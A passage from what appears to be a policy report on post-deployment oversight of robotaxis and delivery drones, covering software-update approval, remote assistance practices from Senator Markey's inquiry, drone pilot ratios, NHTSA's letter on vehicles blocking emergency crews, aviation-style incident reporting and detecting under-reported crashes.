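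Oversight after deployment works only if somebody is looking for the right problem. A software release introduced Waymo's school-bus fault and took about four weeks to reach most of its cars. Only after that did the company detect the first event it knew of. Before any release, engineers should therefore rerun the standard scenarios and a reconstruction of every past failure, including those that caused no crash.

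American federal rules did not require approval for the original driving software, so they do not require it for updates. In countries that use type approval, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects an approved system and to return to the approval authority if it does. This assessment is harder for a learned component. An engineer can see which lines of ordinary code have changed, but retraining can alter every number in a network, and most of those changes may not affect how the car drives.

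A company should need fresh approval when a change takes the system outside what the evidence in its safety case covered, such as adding a new sensor or starting to drive on motorways or in snow. The company could deploy a retrained network on the same streets without fresh approval, within limits agreed beforehand, if the network passed every test in the original safety case and did no worse for any group of road users. Doubling the number of cars per remote assistant should also count as a change, even if the software stays the same.

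### Remote advice and remote driving

In February 2026, US Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Six replied that these staff cannot drive the vehicles. Aurora wrote that its lorries act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Tesla was the exception. As a last resort, its staff can take direct control of a car at up to 2 mph, or up to 10 mph if the driving system grants access. Waymo, one of the six, has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February, it had never used the tool outside training.

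The table combines the companies' letters with later answers that appear in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
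| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms |

Markey's staff treat the longer delay in communicating with Waymo's assistants in the Philippines as a safety risk. They cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but know of none that sets a limit for remote advice. An extra tenth of a second matters little when a person takes several seconds to study the scene and answer. It matters more for Tesla, since a car at 10 mph covers 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. The staff also object that about half of Waymo's assistants hold Philippine rather than American driving licences. This is a fair concern when the answer depends on American traffic law, as it does with school buses. However, Waymo trains these assistants in local rules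 and keeps collisions and other complex emergencies for staff in the United States.

### How often the cars ask for help

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars ask for help. Waymo also treats its ratio of staff to cars as confidential, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per assistant, or fewer if some cars are parked. The assistants work as a pool and do not watch particular cars.

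Those figures set an upper limit on the amount of help. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. If they were never idle and each answer took 30 seconds, they could give about 3.5 answers per trip. The real number could be far lower, since the public figures are consistent with both three answers per trip and one in every hundred trips.

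Critics such as Missy Cummings argue that nobody can interpret a safety record without knowing how much human help the vehicles received. Waymo replies that its software stays in control, resolves most of its questions before an assistant answers, and can reject bad advice. May Mobility adds that companies count requests for help differently, so comparisons could mislead. Several companies also claim that publishing this information would help competitors.

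The claim that a car can reject bad advice is convincing only for some kinds of advice. If an assistant suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But the Waymo in Austin passed a school bus after an assistant answered its query wrongly. It had presumably sent the query because its software could not determine the answer with confidence, and a car cannot reliably reject a wrong answer to a question it could not settle itself.

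Crash rates already reflect any remote help the cars received, so regulators need data on help requests mainly to predict what will happen when the fleet doubles, the network fails or many cars request help at once. They need at least the number of answered requests per thousand miles, the share that changed what the car did, the longest waits and the rate of wrong answers. Companies could give these figures to NHTSA in confidence, using a common definition to address May Mobility's objection. Markey (2026) has asked the agency to investigate remote assistance, and his office announced plans for a bill that would set standards for delay, location, qualifications and reporting.

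Most of the companies say their cars make a safe stop when they lose their connection. This is better evidence that the designers expected failures than that the cars depend on their assistants, which is how Markey's staff interpret it. A mobile-network outage could still make hundreds of cars stop at the same time.

### One pilot and 32 drones

A drone pilot who supervises many aircraft faces the same problem of simultaneous requests, and a drone, unlike a car, cannot stop at the kerb to wait. Wing's ratio is one pilot to 32 aircraft. If each drone needs two minutes of attention once in ten flight hours, there is about a 10% chance that when one drone needs help, another already does. With 100 drones, the chance is 28%. These figures assume problems are unrelated, but a sudden storm could affect every drone at once. A company should therefore set the ratio by testing how its pilots handle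 the worst few minutes rather than a normal day.

If the radio link fails, the drone has to follow a plan it already carries, such as finishing the delivery, circling, returning to base or landing at a reserve site. The plan must be predictable, so that other operators and air traffic controllers know where the drone will go. It must also account for other data lost with the link. If the drone receives ADS-B signals through a ground station, it also loses its information about nearby aircraft when the link fails. A four-minute flight home at 25 m/s would then cover 6 kilometres with no warning of an approaching helicopter. An onboard receiver would keep that information available, but only for aircraft that broadcast ADS-B signals.

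When a mobile phone mast fails, many drones may fly back to base at the same time, so the plan for lost connections also has to keep them apart. No drone-delivery company appears to publish how often its drones lose their connection or its pilots intervene.

### Suspensions and blocked ambulances

NHTSA never licensed most robotaxis, so it has no licence to withdraw, and its main enforcement tool is the recall. States that issue permits can act faster and more narrowly. According to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), California suspended Waymo's motorway service in November after cars entered stretches closed for roadworks. The rest of the service kept running.

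Cities usually see problems first but have little power to fix them. In California and Texas, the state decides whether driverless cars may operate, and the Austin school district could only ask Waymo to stay away at school travel times. California planned to give emergency officials more authority from July 2026. AI Directory reports that under the new rules companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and keep cars out of areas that officials name.

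The federal government also intervened on 8 July 2026, when NHTSA (2026) sent developers a letter describing a "clear pattern" of driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and fire crews, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and cones. The agency demanded that companies focus on the problem and meet with it by the end of the month. The letter names no company, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* finds that the details point towards Waymo.

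The letter sets no pass mark, so nobody can yet tell when a company has complied. But it calls the failure a "functional insufficiency", which signals NHTSA may treat it as a safety problem even if every part works as designed. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the agency is drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

Emergency crews also need a way to move a driverless car that is blocking them. In a Bloomberg interview republished by Claims Journal, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". Under Tesla's guide for the Cybercab, its robotaxi without a steering wheel, crews can move the car from the touchscreen after a camera on the door pillar has checked their identification, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. This could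 take too long at a fire. A bill from Rep. Kevin Mullin would require standard emergency procedures and a 24-hour hotline. Progress could be measured by how long crews wait for an answer and how long it takes to move the car.

### What aviation reports that roads do not

Aircraft operators must report some events in which nobody was hurt. In the United States, for example, they must notify the NTSB immediately of a flight-control failure. European rules give crews and companies 72 hours to report a long list of occurrences, and then require the company to analyse them. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the FAA usually doesn't penalise them if the mistake was unintentional.

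NHTSA refused to add near misses to its crash-reporting order because of the extra work. That objection is reasonable if staff must spend two hours writing up each event, but a robotaxi already records its speed, braking and distance to everything around it, so a company could submit monthly counts automatically. Aviation's confidential reports are harder to copy because they depend on a pilot who knows that something went wrong, and a driverless car has no such person aboard. Remote assistants and maintenance staff could make some of these reports if the law protected them.

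Only part of aviation's oversight system applies to small drones. Part 107, the FAA's general rule for them, requires an operator to report a serious injury, or damage of more than $500 to someone else's property, within ten days, but it does not require the operator to report a near miss with a helicopter.

Aviation also separates investigation from regulation more fully than road transport does. The NTSB is legally responsible for investigating civil aircraft accidents, and it can criticise the FAA because it does not write the FAA's rules. On the road, the NTSB investigates only a few crashes of its choosing, while NHTSA writes the standards, collects the reports and investigates most suspected defects. Holland & Knight (2026) quotes a call to bring mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing, both already used in aviation, to driverless vehicles.

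### Slow declines, bad updates and missing reports

A slow decline in safety is very hard to detect from injuries. Waymo has about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, or fewer than three a week at 4 million miles a week. If that rate rose by 10%, it would take more than six years to distinguish the increase from chance at three standard deviations. The same rise in an event that happens 40 times a week would be detectable in about five months. At present only the company has data on such frequent events, so the public depends on it to check for a decline and act on what it finds.

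The company's staged release is again the fastest way to catch a sudden bad update, and federal crash reports are among the slowest. Outside observers can help when they record every encounter with the vehicles, as Austin's school-bus cameras did. A state with permit powers can then stop the service within days.

Neither a company's own monitoring nor a permit reveals under-reporting. NHTSA's crash-reporting order used to require a monthly report even from companies with no crashes. The 2025 amendment removed that requirement, so a month without a report can now mean either that the company had nothing to report or that it failed to report a crash. Penalties deter some concealment, but NHTSA can impose them only after it discovers an omission. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million in 2024 after failing to report fully that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

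NHTSA already checks company reports against police reports, news stories and complaints, and it could use these checks to estimate the share of crashes that companies fail to report. If police in one city had recorded 50 reportable crashes involving a company's driverless cars and 45 of them appeared in the federal data, about 10% would be missing. NHTSA rejected independent verification partly because it would delay the first report, but auditing a random sample months later would avoid that delay. Police often do not record ignored stop signs and blocked ambulances, so auditors would need access to the cars' own recordings to check for these.
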